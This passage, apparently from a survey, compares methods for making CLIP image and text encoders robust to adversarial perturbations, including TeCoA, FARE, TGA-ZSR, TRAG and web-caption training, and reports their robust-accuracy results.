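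Such settings can change how the methods rank. The TGA-ZSR paper reports 23.84% higher robust accuracy than FARE, while Cui and colleagues find that the two are level at 2/255 and that FARE is one point ahead at 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* notes that the original TGA-ZSR experiments used only Tiny-ImageNet for training, a setup that works less well on ImageNet. It also notes that TeCoA's original recipe used only two PGD steps, and that a later recipe with ten steps and a different optimiser performs better.

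*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two attacks separate by training one copy of the encoder against TeCoA's attack and another against FARE's. Each copy also learns to match part of the other's output on clean pictures, which stops them drifting apart. The final model is a third encoder whose weights are a running average of the two copies' weights. Nguyen and colleagues report that it outperforms either copy trained alone.

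Captions of web images can also replace class labels, because the caption can serve as the text to attack. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on image-caption pairs from the web with CLIP's original contrastive loss and reports better robustness than earlier methods. The same loss on ImageNet brought no improvement, so the gain seems to come from the web data. When Cui and colleagues trained all the methods on the same web pairs, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reached 28.98% robust accuracy in classification, compared with 30.14% for FARE and 35.05% for TRAG.

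*Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains CLIP adversarially from scratch on a web-scale dataset instead of fine-tuning a pretrained model. Its largest model took about a week to train on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. All these methods protect only the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies FARE's idea to the text encoder, so that small changes to a text's wording don't move its embedding far.
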